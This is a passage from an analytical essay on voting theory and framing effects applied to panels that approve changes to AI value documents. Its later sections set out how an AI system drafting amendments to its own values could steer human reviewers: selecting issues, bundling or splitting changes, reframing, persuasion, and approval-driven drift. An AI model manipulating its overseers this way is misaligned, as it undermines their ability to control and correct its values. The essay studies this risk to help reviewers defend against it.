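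Brams and colleagues call the result a dubious compromise. They suggest that many voters saw the three propositions as linked, since all three involved public spending on the environment and voters tended to support or oppose them together. But a ballot records only the combination a voter chose, not how she ranked the other seven. Someone who voted yes to everything may have been content to win two out of three. If the voters had separable preferences and cared equally about each proposition, the result was the best available by the utility score. The ballots therefore show that a combination with little direct support can win, but not that anyone regretted the outcome.

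Brams and colleagues found a more severe paradox when they looked at all 28 propositions together. They do not consider this surprising, and it would be hard to avoid with about 268 million possible combinations of answers.

It is also uncertain how common linked preferences are. With two propositions, a voter can rank the four combinations in 24 ways, and in 16 of them her preferred answer to at least one question depends on the other. With three propositions, only 384 of the 40,320 possible rankings have no such links. These counts treat every ranking as equally likely, which Brams and colleagues say is surely untrue of their voters. Survey research cited by Jones and colleagues found that people's preferences are more often separable than linked, even on related issues.

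Money often links one question to another. A voter may support either of two bond issues but fear the debt from having both. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, modelled voters who care about total cost and found that they have nonseparable preferences in all but the most extreme cases. A reviewer who will accept only so much new discretion for an AI system is in a similar position, because each power she grants makes her less willing to grant others.

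### Voting in sequence and trading votes

The panel could have avoided the bad result by voting on X, announcing the outcome, and only then voting on Y. X would still have passed 2–1. The second vote would then have been between X alone and both X and Y, and Gita and Hal would have rejected Y. If the panel had begun with Y, Y would have passed, and Gita and Hal would then have rejected X. In either order, the last vote is between two complete results, and a Condorcet loser cannot win that vote. Lacy and Niou conclude that sequential voting prevents the selection of Condorcet losers and of results that everyone likes least.

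The order still matters, since starting with X leads to X only and starting with Y leads to Y only. The proposer who sets the order therefore decides whether the system gets its wider power. In this example, the proposer would lose that advantage if reviewers looked ahead. If the panel begins with Y, Iris can foresee that passing it leads to Y only and rejecting it leads to X only, so she votes against a change she wants and gets her second choice. But reviewers can look ahead only if they know that X is coming. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* describes sequential voting as only a partial escape from these paradoxes.

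Lacy and Niou find that trading votes also prevents the worst results. Hal could promise to vote against Y if Gita votes against X. Both changes would then fail, which each prefers to unlogged withholding. Without a promise, each would rather the other gave way, because Gita gets her favourite result if only Hal drops his support for Y, and Hal gets his if only Gita drops her support for X. If both wait, they get the result that both like least.

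Voters who cannot talk to each other face a further difficulty. *Combinatorial Voting* (Ahn and Oliveros 2010) compares it to bidding in separate auctions for two items that are useful only as a pair. Suppose nearly every voter in a large election wants two propositions to pass together and slightly prefers neither to only one. A few oppose both, and a few want only the first. One would expect both to pass easily.

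However, a strategic voter knows that her vote on the first proposition matters only if the other voters are evenly split. About half of them must then oppose both propositions. The rest include some who want only the first, so supporters of the second are a minority and it will fail. She would rather have neither than the first alone, so she votes no on the first. In the only equilibrium that Ahn and Oliveros consider reasonable, the voters who want both propositions vote against both, and both fail even though almost everyone wanted the pair.

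Few voters are likely to reason this way, and panel members who meet in a room don't need to, because they can tell each other what they will do. Lacy and Niou similarly observe that legislatures are better suited than referendums to sequential voting and trading. A developer who collects reviewers' votes privately and all at once is running something closer to a referendum.

### Voting on packages

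Brams and colleagues would rather let people vote directly on combinations of propositions. For two or three related propositions, which give four or eight combinations, they recommend approval voting or the Borda count. If Gita, Hal and Iris used the Borda count, each would give three points to their first choice among the four combinations, two to their second, one to their third and none to their last. Passing only X would get six points, passing only Y five, passing neither four and passing both three. The panel would adopt only X, which is the Condorcet winner, and passing both, the Condorcet loser, would come last.

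Asking each reviewer for only one package would be a mistake. Suppose a panel of five has two people like Iris, plus Gita, Hal and a member who wants no change and likes "both" least. "Both" would win with two votes, although the other three reviewers rank it last. Pliny's three-way count had a similar flaw, because release could win without a majority preferring it to banishment.

The number of packages doubles with each added question, so seventeen proposals have 131,072 combinations, far too many to rank. Brams and colleagues suggest sorting California's 28 propositions into about ten sets of related ones, which would still give voters some 60 to 90 choices. Whoever decided which propositions belong together would have the power that Pliny and the pizza seller tried to use. If the same AI system drafted the value changes and sorted them into sets, voting on packages would do little to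 reduce its influence.

### When to combine and when to divide

Bundling and dividing questions both carry risks, and the choice between them depends mainly on whether a reviewer's answer to one question is affected by the outcome of another. When it isn't, and the questions matter about equally, separate votes are hard to improve on, because the majority gets what it wants on each question and the proposer has no groups to design. Bundling such questions does little harm if the reviewers mostly agree or the groups are chosen at random, but it does a great deal of harm if an informed proposer with different aims chooses the groups.

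When the answers do depend on each other, separate simultaneous votes are riskier than a single vote on the whole bundle. The single vote compares a complete result with the status quo, so a majority can reject a combination it dislikes. But the majority may also lose a better combination, as Gita and Iris would lose the one in which only X passes. Strong feelings can have the same effect as linked questions, as in the example where each voter disliked one proposal more than she valued the other two.

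A proposer who understands the panel can therefore do harm by joining questions that reviewers would answer independently or by splitting questions that they would not. Single-subject laws, which forbid unrelated matters in one bill, address only harmful joining. X and Y concern the same subject, and the trouble came from splitting them. Reviewers can often detect harmful splitting by asking, before they vote on a change, whether their vote depends on which of the other pending changes pass. Gita would answer that she wants X only if the log stays, but to say so she has to know that someone has proposed dropping it.

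## Describing the same change in different words

A proposer who puts a single change to a vote, without combining it with other changes or splitting it up, still has to describe it. Suppose the change would have an AI system point out most of the mistakes it notices in users' work, whether or not they ask. The proposer could write that the system will mention 90% of the mistakes or that it will keep quiet about 10% of them, which is the same fact. She could also write that the change makes the system more honest or that it makes the system less kind. Both may be true, but they are different facts and appeal to different concerns.

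In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001), the political scientist James Druckman distinguished equivalency framing, which states the same facts in different words, from emphasis framing, which draws attention to different considerations. A reviewer who accepts the 90% version and rejects the 10% version seems to contradict herself, but one who accepts "more honest" and rejects "less kind" may just have been thinking of different things each time.

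### The disease problem

In the best-known experiment on equivalency framing, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between a programme with a certain result and a risky one. One group of 152 read the results described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

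| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose certain | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Saves 200 people | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so the two certain programmes are equivalent, as are the two risky ones. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

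They explained it by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. When the options are described in terms of lives saved, the reference point is 600 deaths. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so it looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the options are described in terms of deaths, the reference point is that nobody dies. Losing 400 people then feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better.

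A series of value changes also gives the proposer a choice of reference points. When the three reviewers voted on (0,6), the status quo for volunteered reasoning was 3 and the baseline was 5. The proposer could truthfully tell them that the draft doubled the system's explanations, from 3 to 6, or that it raised them by a fifth, from 5 to 6. Doubling sounds much better, but only because the proposer's previous draft had cut the explanations.

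### How well the result has held up

The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), repeated the disease problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. The gap between the two wordings was 0.60 standard deviations (a measure called Cohen's d), compared with 1.13 in the original 1981 experiment. A d of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of at most about 29 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original. The effect was about the same size in the United States and elsewhere, and in the laboratory and online.

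*To save or lose?* (2022) reports results from a variation on the problem, given to 102,830 people in 49 countries. The effect appeared in every country and was about as large as Klein and colleagues had found.

The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the wordings might not be equivalent. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme better in that version. Joe and Leif (2013) tested his idea in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and concluded that the effect persists when the wording is precise.

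*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports the most interesting failure. In the autumn of 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans how their state should loosen its pandemic rules, with 600 deaths a week at stake. Answers to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But the gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID, the people with most reason to take the question seriously. That group was too small to settle anything, but its result is a reason to doubt that people resist framing when the subject is familiar and serious. Gaines also compares his result with eleven other estimates from 2020, most of which were at least as large as Klein and colleagues' figure.

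He included a third wording that gave both the deaths and the lives saved. More people chose the certain option under this wording than under either of the one-sided ones. So giving both sides doesn't necessarily reveal a neutral opinion that the one-sided wordings had distorted.

Klein and colleagues also tested an older finding that is closer to the language of written values. In a 1941 study, 62% of American respondents said no when asked whether their country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found a wording effect in the same direction in 97% of their samples. Whoever drafts a list of what an AI system may and must not do faces the same choice of verbs in almost every line.

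### A frame as a dimension in one person's head

Emphasis framing works more like making an issue dimension salient, as the summary about transparency did for reviewer B.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List built a general model of this in *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013) and related papers. Options have properties, but in any given context only some of those properties, which Dietrich and List call motivationally salient, count for the person choosing. The person also has a fixed ranking of sets of properties, which they call a weighing relation. If M is the set of salient properties, she prefers option x to option y exactly when x's properties in M rank above y's.

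They prove that two conditions are enough to characterise such a person, given a technical assumption about which sets of properties can become salient. First, she is indifferent between two options that have the same salient properties. Second, her preference between two options stays the same when further properties that neither option has become salient. If her preferences meet both conditions, a single weighing relation can explain all of them, however much they vary between contexts.

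Suppose a reviewer called Nora is considering the draft that would have the system point out users' mistakes. The draft has the property of honesty, because the system would tell users what it thinks of their work. The status quo has the property of kindness, because the system spares users' feelings. Nora would most like a system with both properties, then one with only kindness, then one with only honesty, and last one with neither.

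| What counts for Nora | Draft has | Status quo has | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Honesty | Nothing | Yes |
| Kindness | Nothing | Kindness | No |
| Honesty and kindness | Honesty | Kindness | No |

If Nora considers only the quality the proposer mentions, she approves the change when the proposer calls it "more honest" and rejects it when the proposer calls it "less kind". Her weighing relation is the same in every row. She would have voted no if she had considered both qualities, so by her own standards "more honest" misled her. If she had cared more about honesty than kindness, "less kind" would have misled her instead.

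Once Nora has approved the change, the proposer can draft its reversal and call that "kinder". If Nora thinks only of kindness this time, she approves the reversal too. Ana needed three board members with different rankings to get a cycle, but here one person with consistent values produces a cycle because the description changes between votes.

Nora is unusually forgetful. Anyone who reads that a system will point out people's mistakes is likely to think of their feelings without being reminded, and shifting weights like reviewer B's are more realistic than concerns that vanish. The model fits better when a draft affects something that reviewers care about but seldom think of, such as who can read the system's logs. If the description leaves that out, reviewers may give it no weight at all.

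### A lone reviewer who goes in circles

In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May tested whether one person's preferences can cycle even when every criterion stays in view. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
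| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X is better than Y on intelligence and wealth, Y is better than Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is better than X on looks and wealth. A student who always chooses the partner who is better on two of the three criteria will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Seventeen of the 62 students did so. The criteria have the same pattern of rankings as the library board, with intelligence in Ana's place, looks in Ben's and wealth in Cleo's.

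May's figures are weaker evidence than they look. The students as a group chose X over Y by 39 to 23, Y over Z by 57 to 5, and Z over X by 33 to 29. If each student had answered the three questions independently at those rates, about 20 of them would have made circular choices by chance. Seventeen did, and the other 45 had consistent rankings. We can't tell from the experiment whether the seventeen were choosing whichever option won on more criteria or were unsure and might have answered differently the next day. A proposer can plan a sequence of comparisons if a reviewer's circular preferences are stable, but if the reviewer is unsure, the proposer can only hope that a sequence works.

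A reviewer who does count criteria can be exploited. Suppose she judges three possible manners for the system by honesty, kindness and brevity, and the manners form the same pattern as X, Y and Z. The proposer can lead her from one manner to the next and back to the first, with an improvement on two criteria at every step. Suppose each draft also makes the system keep conversation records for one more week, and she thinks a week is too little to outweigh the improvement. After three steps, she is back to the manner she started with, but the system keeps records three weeks longer.

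Dividing a question can also mislead one person, as it misled Gita, Hal and Iris. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions on the same page, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices, which only 3% made, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

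These people saw both decisions together and had instructions to look at both before answering. A reviewer who gets one draft this month and another the next has less chance to consider their combined effect.

### When frames lose their force

Most framing experiments give people one description and no reason to doubt it. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman varied the speaker. Participants read about government help for the poor, described as either a humanitarian matter or a matter of public spending. The description affected their opinions when he attributed it to Colin Powell, the retired general, but not when he attributed it to the talk-show host Jerry Springer. Reviewers who distrust an AI system's account of its own drafts would be similarly protected, but they would lose that protection as they came to trust the system.

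Frames also have less effect when people hear opposing ones. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and Druckman (2007) gave people various combinations of arguments about limits on urban growth and about a rally by a hate group. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out. A strong frame beat a weak one, and repeating a weak frame did little to strengthen it. Druckman had found a similar pattern for equivalency framing in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). The effects shrank or disappeared when people also saw the opposite wording or discussed the problem with others who had seen it. If all the members of a panel have read the same summary, their discussion may never expose them to the other wording.

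*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, also found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects when frames compete, and negligible effects on behaviour. It is hard to say whether a reviewer's vote is more like an attitude or a behaviour. If framing fails to change behaviour because acting takes effort, a panel vote may still shift with the reviewer's attitude, since voting takes almost no effort.

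People with settled opinions are harder to persuade. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration and found that voters relied on their existing party loyalties regardless of the frame. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (2022) reports that warnings about losses made people in 84 countries more anxious than messages about gains, but which message people saw had little or no effect on their attitudes to policy.

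Ballot questions are the nearest public equivalent to a draft that reviewers can only accept or reject. In January 2012 the British pollster Lord Ashcroft tested different questions for Scotland's coming referendum. When people were asked whether they agreed that Scotland should be an independent country, 41% said yes. When the question offered remaining in the United Kingdom as the alternative, 33% chose independence. An eight-point difference would decide a close vote, but neither wording brought support near a majority. The Electoral Commission later advised against the words "Do you agree", and the government dropped them.

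Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan (2015), in *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?*, found that the effect of ballot wording fades once voters have information from a campaign. That is reassuring about referendums, which usually have campaigns. But a value change may have no organised opponents, and reviewers may get most of their information from the proposer.

### Reframing as heresthetics or as persuasion

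Riker never drew a firm line between rhetoric and heresthetics. McLean (2002), in *William H. Riker and the Invention of Heresthetic(s)*, quotes a sentence from 1993 in which politicians use "rhetorical and heresthetical maneuvers" together to decide which issues a group considers. In another definition, Riker described heresthetics as manipulating "the structure of tastes and alternatives". If tastes have a structure, choosing which of them a description appeals to looks like heresthetics. Drew and colleagues also lean toward this view when they define heresthetics as the art of exploiting an audience's latent attitudes.

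Riker's last book, *The Strategy of Rhetoric* (1996), instead treats the choice of themes as part of rhetoric. It studies the campaign to ratify the American Constitution. Under its principle of dominance, when one side is winning the argument on a theme, the other side stops talking about it. Under its principle of dispersion, when neither side is winning, both drop the theme. Each side therefore emphasises what suits it, which is emphasis framing under another name. Drew and colleagues later adapted both principles as advice for herestheticians.

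Dietrich and List's model separates persuasion from heresthetics more cleanly than Riker's own usage does. A description persuades Nora if it changes her beliefs about which properties the draft has, or how she ranks honesty against kindness. It is heresthetic if it changes only which of these properties count when she votes, and leaves her beliefs and ranking as they were. This distinction is useful for choosing a response. Evidence can correct a false belief, but Nora believed nothing false when she approved the "more honest" draft, so she needed somebody to mention kindness rather than fact-check the description.

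In practice one sentence can do both. In *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (2003), Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full, and that listeners who hear "half empty" tend to infer that it was. "Half empty" and "half full" are logically equivalent, but the choice between them carries information. If a proposer writes that a change makes the system more honest, Nora may infer that somebody has found the present system dishonest. That new belief may be false even though the description is true. Because the choice of wording can carry information, a person who reacts differently to equivalent descriptions isn't always being irrational.

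### AI models as assistant reviewers

A developer with many drafts to review may ask other AI models to read them first. These models help against framing only if it affects them less than it affects people. Recent experiments on this are discouraging.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a choice, A or B, on which people's lives depend. Each model answered 20 times under each of two wordings that Wang and Zhang call logically equivalent. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers when the wording emphasised the individual's survival and in 68.8% when it emphasised everyone's survival.

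In the individual wording, every living human must choose A or B. "You" will survive if you choose A, but you will die if you choose B and fewer than 50% of people do the same. In the collective wording, if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than 50% choose B, everyone will survive.

The two wordings are not logically equivalent. The collective wording doesn't state that people who choose A survive when A wins. It also gives no outcome for an exact tie, while the individual wording implies that people who choose B survive one. Wang and Zhang's table of outcomes fills both gaps with what a reader would infer. The individual wording also has a gap, because it implies but does not state that people who choose B survive when enough others join them.

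Most readers would still think the two texts describe the same game, and the gaps probably explain little of the result. A tie is very unlikely in a vote of all humanity, and even without the promise, A is never more dangerous for the person choosing, because B is the option that the text says can lead to death. The reason to choose B is to protect others who choose it, and only the collective wording mentions that everyone could survive. This makes the experiment a test of emphasis framing more than of equivalency framing. Several things change between the wordings at once, so nobody can tell which of them changed the models' choices.

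The change is still remarkably large, although its size varied between model families. The three Mistral models never chose B under the individual wording and always chose it under the collective one. The DeepSeek models' rate of choosing B rose only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance. Wang and Zhang kept the randomness of the answers low, so a model's 20 answers to one prompt were nearly repeats. The 1,640 answers collected for each wording are therefore closer to 82 observations, and many of the 82 come from versions of the same few products.

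Reasoning before answering may make models less sensitive to the wording. With reasoning off, B's share was 5.4% under the individual wording and 81.1% under the collective one, a gap of about 76 percentage points. With reasoning on, the shares were 0.3% and 25.4%, a gap of about 25 points. But the answers with and without reasoning came from different mixes of models, so some of the difference may be due to the models themselves.

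The wording around a draft can matter as much as the description of it. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026), seven models played two games about sharing resources. In one, each model chose how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a common pool. The researchers filled in an answer beforehand, told the model it could change that answer, and measured how much more likely the model became to give it. In the common-pool game, every number they tried became more likely on average, including 26, which no sensible strategy would lead to.

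The number's influence depended heavily on the wording that introduced it. Telling the model to choose whatever it preferred weakened that influence in both games. Presenting the number as the system's suggestion strengthened it in the common-pool game but not in the other. The same model could follow the number closely under one sentence and almost ignore it under another, so a developer who finds a model resistant under one set of instructions can't assume it will be resistant under others. The GPT models also ran with reasoning switched off. An assistant that receives a draft marked "recommended" is in a similar position to the models in these games, but neither study asked models to review changes to an AI system's values.

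The proposer can try a thousand descriptions on a copy of the assistant and submit the one it rates highest, which she could never do with a human reviewer like Nora. Adding more assistants may not help much, since ten copies that read the same description are likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation. Developers can also test the assistant repeatedly, by giving it several descriptions of one draft and checking whether its verdict changes. But if the proposer wrote all of those descriptions, they may all leave out the same concern.

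## An AI system that drafts changes to its own values

Companies that train AI models write down the values they want those models to have. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. As of late 2026, people still decide what both documents say, but models have begun to contribute to them.

### How developers revise these documents

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. Dozens of people have written parts of the text. Updates usually start from public feedback, problems that staff notice during testing, changes in safety policy, or new products. The account does not mention models drafting any of it.

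OpenAI announces the changes in bundles. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, each in a few lines. The August 2026 update covered teenagers' interactions with the assistant and users' false premises, removed outdated guidance, added a section on the assistant's capabilities and limits, and made some smaller changes. The notes announce decisions that people had already made, and they don't show whether the approvers considered the changes one at a time.

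*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic's preface to the web edition credits Amanda Askell with most of the text and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts of it. Anthropic expects to keep revising the document, and promises to work with Claude to find reasons to update the norms it trains Claude on and to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it.

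These promises leave open whether a future Claude would comment on amendments or draft them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi proposes a firmer commitment, under which Anthropic would always ask both Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change and say so publicly if it overrode either of them. Anthropic has not described this as its practice.

Consulting the model is reasonable, since it may notice problems that its developers miss. But Anthropic warns in the constitution that any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and these might also lead it to give bad advice. Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training, so an amendment shaped by one version's advice can influence the version that comments on the next amendment.

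### A trial in which a model drafted amendments

OpenAI has already tried having a model propose changes to a value document. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

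OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Model Spec. The ranker then applied the changed text, and the process kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The research team revised proposals by hand and put them through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

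People therefore kept control of the outcome, and the participants never voted on the final proposals. OpenAI lists the lack of a vote as a limitation, because its interpretation may not match what the participants meant. In earlier pilot studies, OpenAI had asked around 1,000 people to review proposed rules as well as model behaviour.

The trial still involved several choices that can give a proposer influence. OpenAI selected the prompts in advance and acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. Participants also judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could say, for example, how a model should handle erotica without considering children's safety. Such questions may be linked, as the wider power and the log were for Gita.

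OpenAI also sorted proposals into clarifications, which fit the existing principles, and changes of principle. This distinction is useful, but a reviewer may read a proposal less carefully if it is labeled a "clarification". Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone used these choices to steer the result.

### What each device demands of a proposer

A system that wanted to steer a panel would need different abilities for different devices.

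| Device | What the proposer needs |
|---|---|
| Raising or adding an issue dimension | The reviewers' positions and weights, and a way to find issues that split a majority |
| Adapting each proposal to the last vote | Several rounds, and good forecasts of which drafts will pass |
| Combining or dividing questions | The reviewers' opinions on each question, and a search through possible groupings |
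| Redescribing a change | Fluent writing, and a sense of which concerns a description will bring to mind |

Predicting opinions matters in every row of the table. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on some of the choices, and they predicted the rest more accurately than a rule that assumed left-wing volunteers always chose Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers always chose Bolsonaro's.

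That rule is a weak baseline, but beating it suggests that the models had learned preferences that cut across party lines. A proposer needs to know such preferences to divide a majority. The models included LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are several generations old, so current models may well do better.

A panel's voting record would be much shorter than a national dataset, but reviewers also leave comments. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on workplace policy. GPT-4.1 then read each transcript and estimated the person's support for a proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers showed people these estimates and let people dispute them. A proposer could make similar estimates from reviewers' comments and keep the estimates private.

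### How hard it is to choose the issues

Once a proposer knows the reviewers' positions, it has to work out which issues to raise. *Manipulating Elections by Selecting Issues* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies this as a computational problem. In the model, every voter and candidate has a position on every issue. A campaign chooses which issues voters will consider, and each voter supports the candidate whose positions on those issues alone are closest to their own.

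In their illustration, all voters want universal health coverage and environmental regulation, and a slight majority wants to restrict immigration. One candidate supports health coverage, regulation and immigration, and the other opposes all three. The second candidate loses in a landslide if voters consider all three issues, but may narrowly win if they consider only immigration.

The method can be applied to reviewers A, B and C, with the draft at (6,7) and the baseline at (4,5) as the two candidates. For each reviewer and issue, it takes the baseline's squared distance from the reviewer's position and subtracts the draft's. A positive result means the draft is closer to the reviewer's position on that issue.

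| Reviewer | Overriding | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −20 | −32 |
| B | −4 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 16 | −4 | 12 |

The draft gets C's vote if reviewers consider only overriding, and B's if they consider only volunteered reasoning. A proposer who wants it to pass should raise both issues, because then B and C both support it.

With two issues there are only three selections to check, but each extra issue roughly doubles the number. Lu and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, even with just two candidates. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. No fast method can even guarantee a proposer any fixed fraction of the most votes they could win, unless fast methods exist for a whole class of problems believed to be hard.

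This hardness result offers limited reassurance, because results of this kind concern the worst cases as the number of issues grows. Lu and colleagues note that the problem becomes tractable when the number of issues has a fixed limit. With twenty issues, there are about a million possible selections, and an ordinary computer can check them all for a panel of twelve. If every issue has only two positions, a fast method also wins at least half the maximum support in a two-candidate contest.

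When a single reviewer compares a draft with the status quo, the proposer hardly has to search for which issues to raise. It can mention the ones on which she would prefer the draft and leave out the others, as the "more honest" description did for Nora. With one reviewer, the search becomes hard only when the draft has to beat several alternatives at once.

As the number of issues rises, the number of ways to group them grows faster than the number of ways to select among them. A computer can check every grouping of the eleven issues in Jones and colleagues' simulations, but twenty issues can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways. With that many, a proposer would need shortcuts and might miss the best grouping, but it may only need one that passes.

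For a manipulator, the model's largest weakness is that its voters are as forgetful as Nora and ignore every issue the campaign leaves out. Reviewers with the full text of an amendment can think of other issues themselves.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

Much more evidence exists about AI systems' ability to change opinions than about their ability to restructure choices. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Most participants talked to a model instructed to move them towards a particular position. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

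Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Most of this is rhetoric in Riker's sense, because the models offered people new reasons to change their minds. The experiment also included moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds. This is closer to heresthetics, and it was significantly less effective than simply asking the model to persuade. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with a statement, so they did not test whether reframing can swing a close vote between two options.

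Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions about 3 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and about two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later. So although letting reviewers question the drafting system about its proposals seems an obvious safeguard, it also lets the system address them in conversation, its more persuasive format.

These models date from May 2025 or earlier. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because of these two studies, there is better evidence for fluent redescription than for the other abilities a proposer would need, but neither tested whether a model could win approval for changes to its own values.

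### Voting strategy and repeated rounds

A proposer also has to work out how a rule turns votes into outcomes. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill. A model receives a preference ranking, everyone else's ballots and a voting rule, and submits its own ballot. A program checks every ballot the model could have cast to determine whether an insincere vote would have helped and which vote would have helped most.

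The design has 600 elections and would produce 9,600 answers from four models under four sets of instructions. It separates a model that misses an opportunity to vote strategically from one that votes insincerely when there is nothing to gain. But Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report only the program's own baselines, not results from models, so the benchmark doesn't yet show whether language models vote strategically.

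They do cite earlier work that trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit, while instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round, was comparatively hard. But an AI system that drafts its own amendments chooses what other people vote on and casts no vote itself, so its task is different.

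Adapting proposals to past votes also takes time. With four updates a year, a proposer would get few rounds with human approvers. It could test proposals against predicted reviewer responses much more often, as OpenAI's automated process did with the ranker, but errors in those predictions could accumulate.

If a system predicts each reviewer's vote correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a draft it expects to pass 2–1 will pass about 83% of the time. The three-vote route from the baseline to (0,6), which all three reviewers like less than the baseline, would succeed as planned about 57% of the time. After an unexpected rejection, the system could plan a new route from the position the panel had reached. None of the studies described here had an AI system lead people through such a sequence.

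### Approval as a filter

A system's drafts can become manipulative without the system planning any of this. If reviewers approve one kind of summary more often, and the developer trains the next version on approved examples, that kind of summary will become more common.

Suppose half the system's summaries are balanced and half are one-sided. Reviewers approve 50% of the drafts with balanced summaries and 60% of those with one-sided ones, and the next version writes the two kinds in the same proportions as the approved drafts. One-sided summaries then make up about 55% of its output, and 86% after ten such rounds. This can happen without anyone telling the system to mislead people, and without the system understanding why some summaries succeed.

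The same process can favour proposals that combine changes. Suppose a system submitted three proposals to reviewers A, B and C: one for more overriding, one for more volunteered reasoning, and one for both. Only the third would pass. Training on that result would teach the system to combine changes, although a majority had rejected each change on its own.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that the calculation above may exaggerate the effect of copying. Training open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier study increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Choosing among possible replies worked better. At each turn, another model predicted which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and the system used that one. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for models that their developers had already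 trained extensively, possibly because those models' replies varied less.

OpenAI's automated process also generated proposals and kept those that scored well. The score measured agreement with the participants' rankings, which is a sensible target, but it depended on how a model acting as the ranker interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI warns that the results can change with the model used. A phrase might therefore be kept because one model interprets it in a way that raises the score, even if people would interpret it differently.

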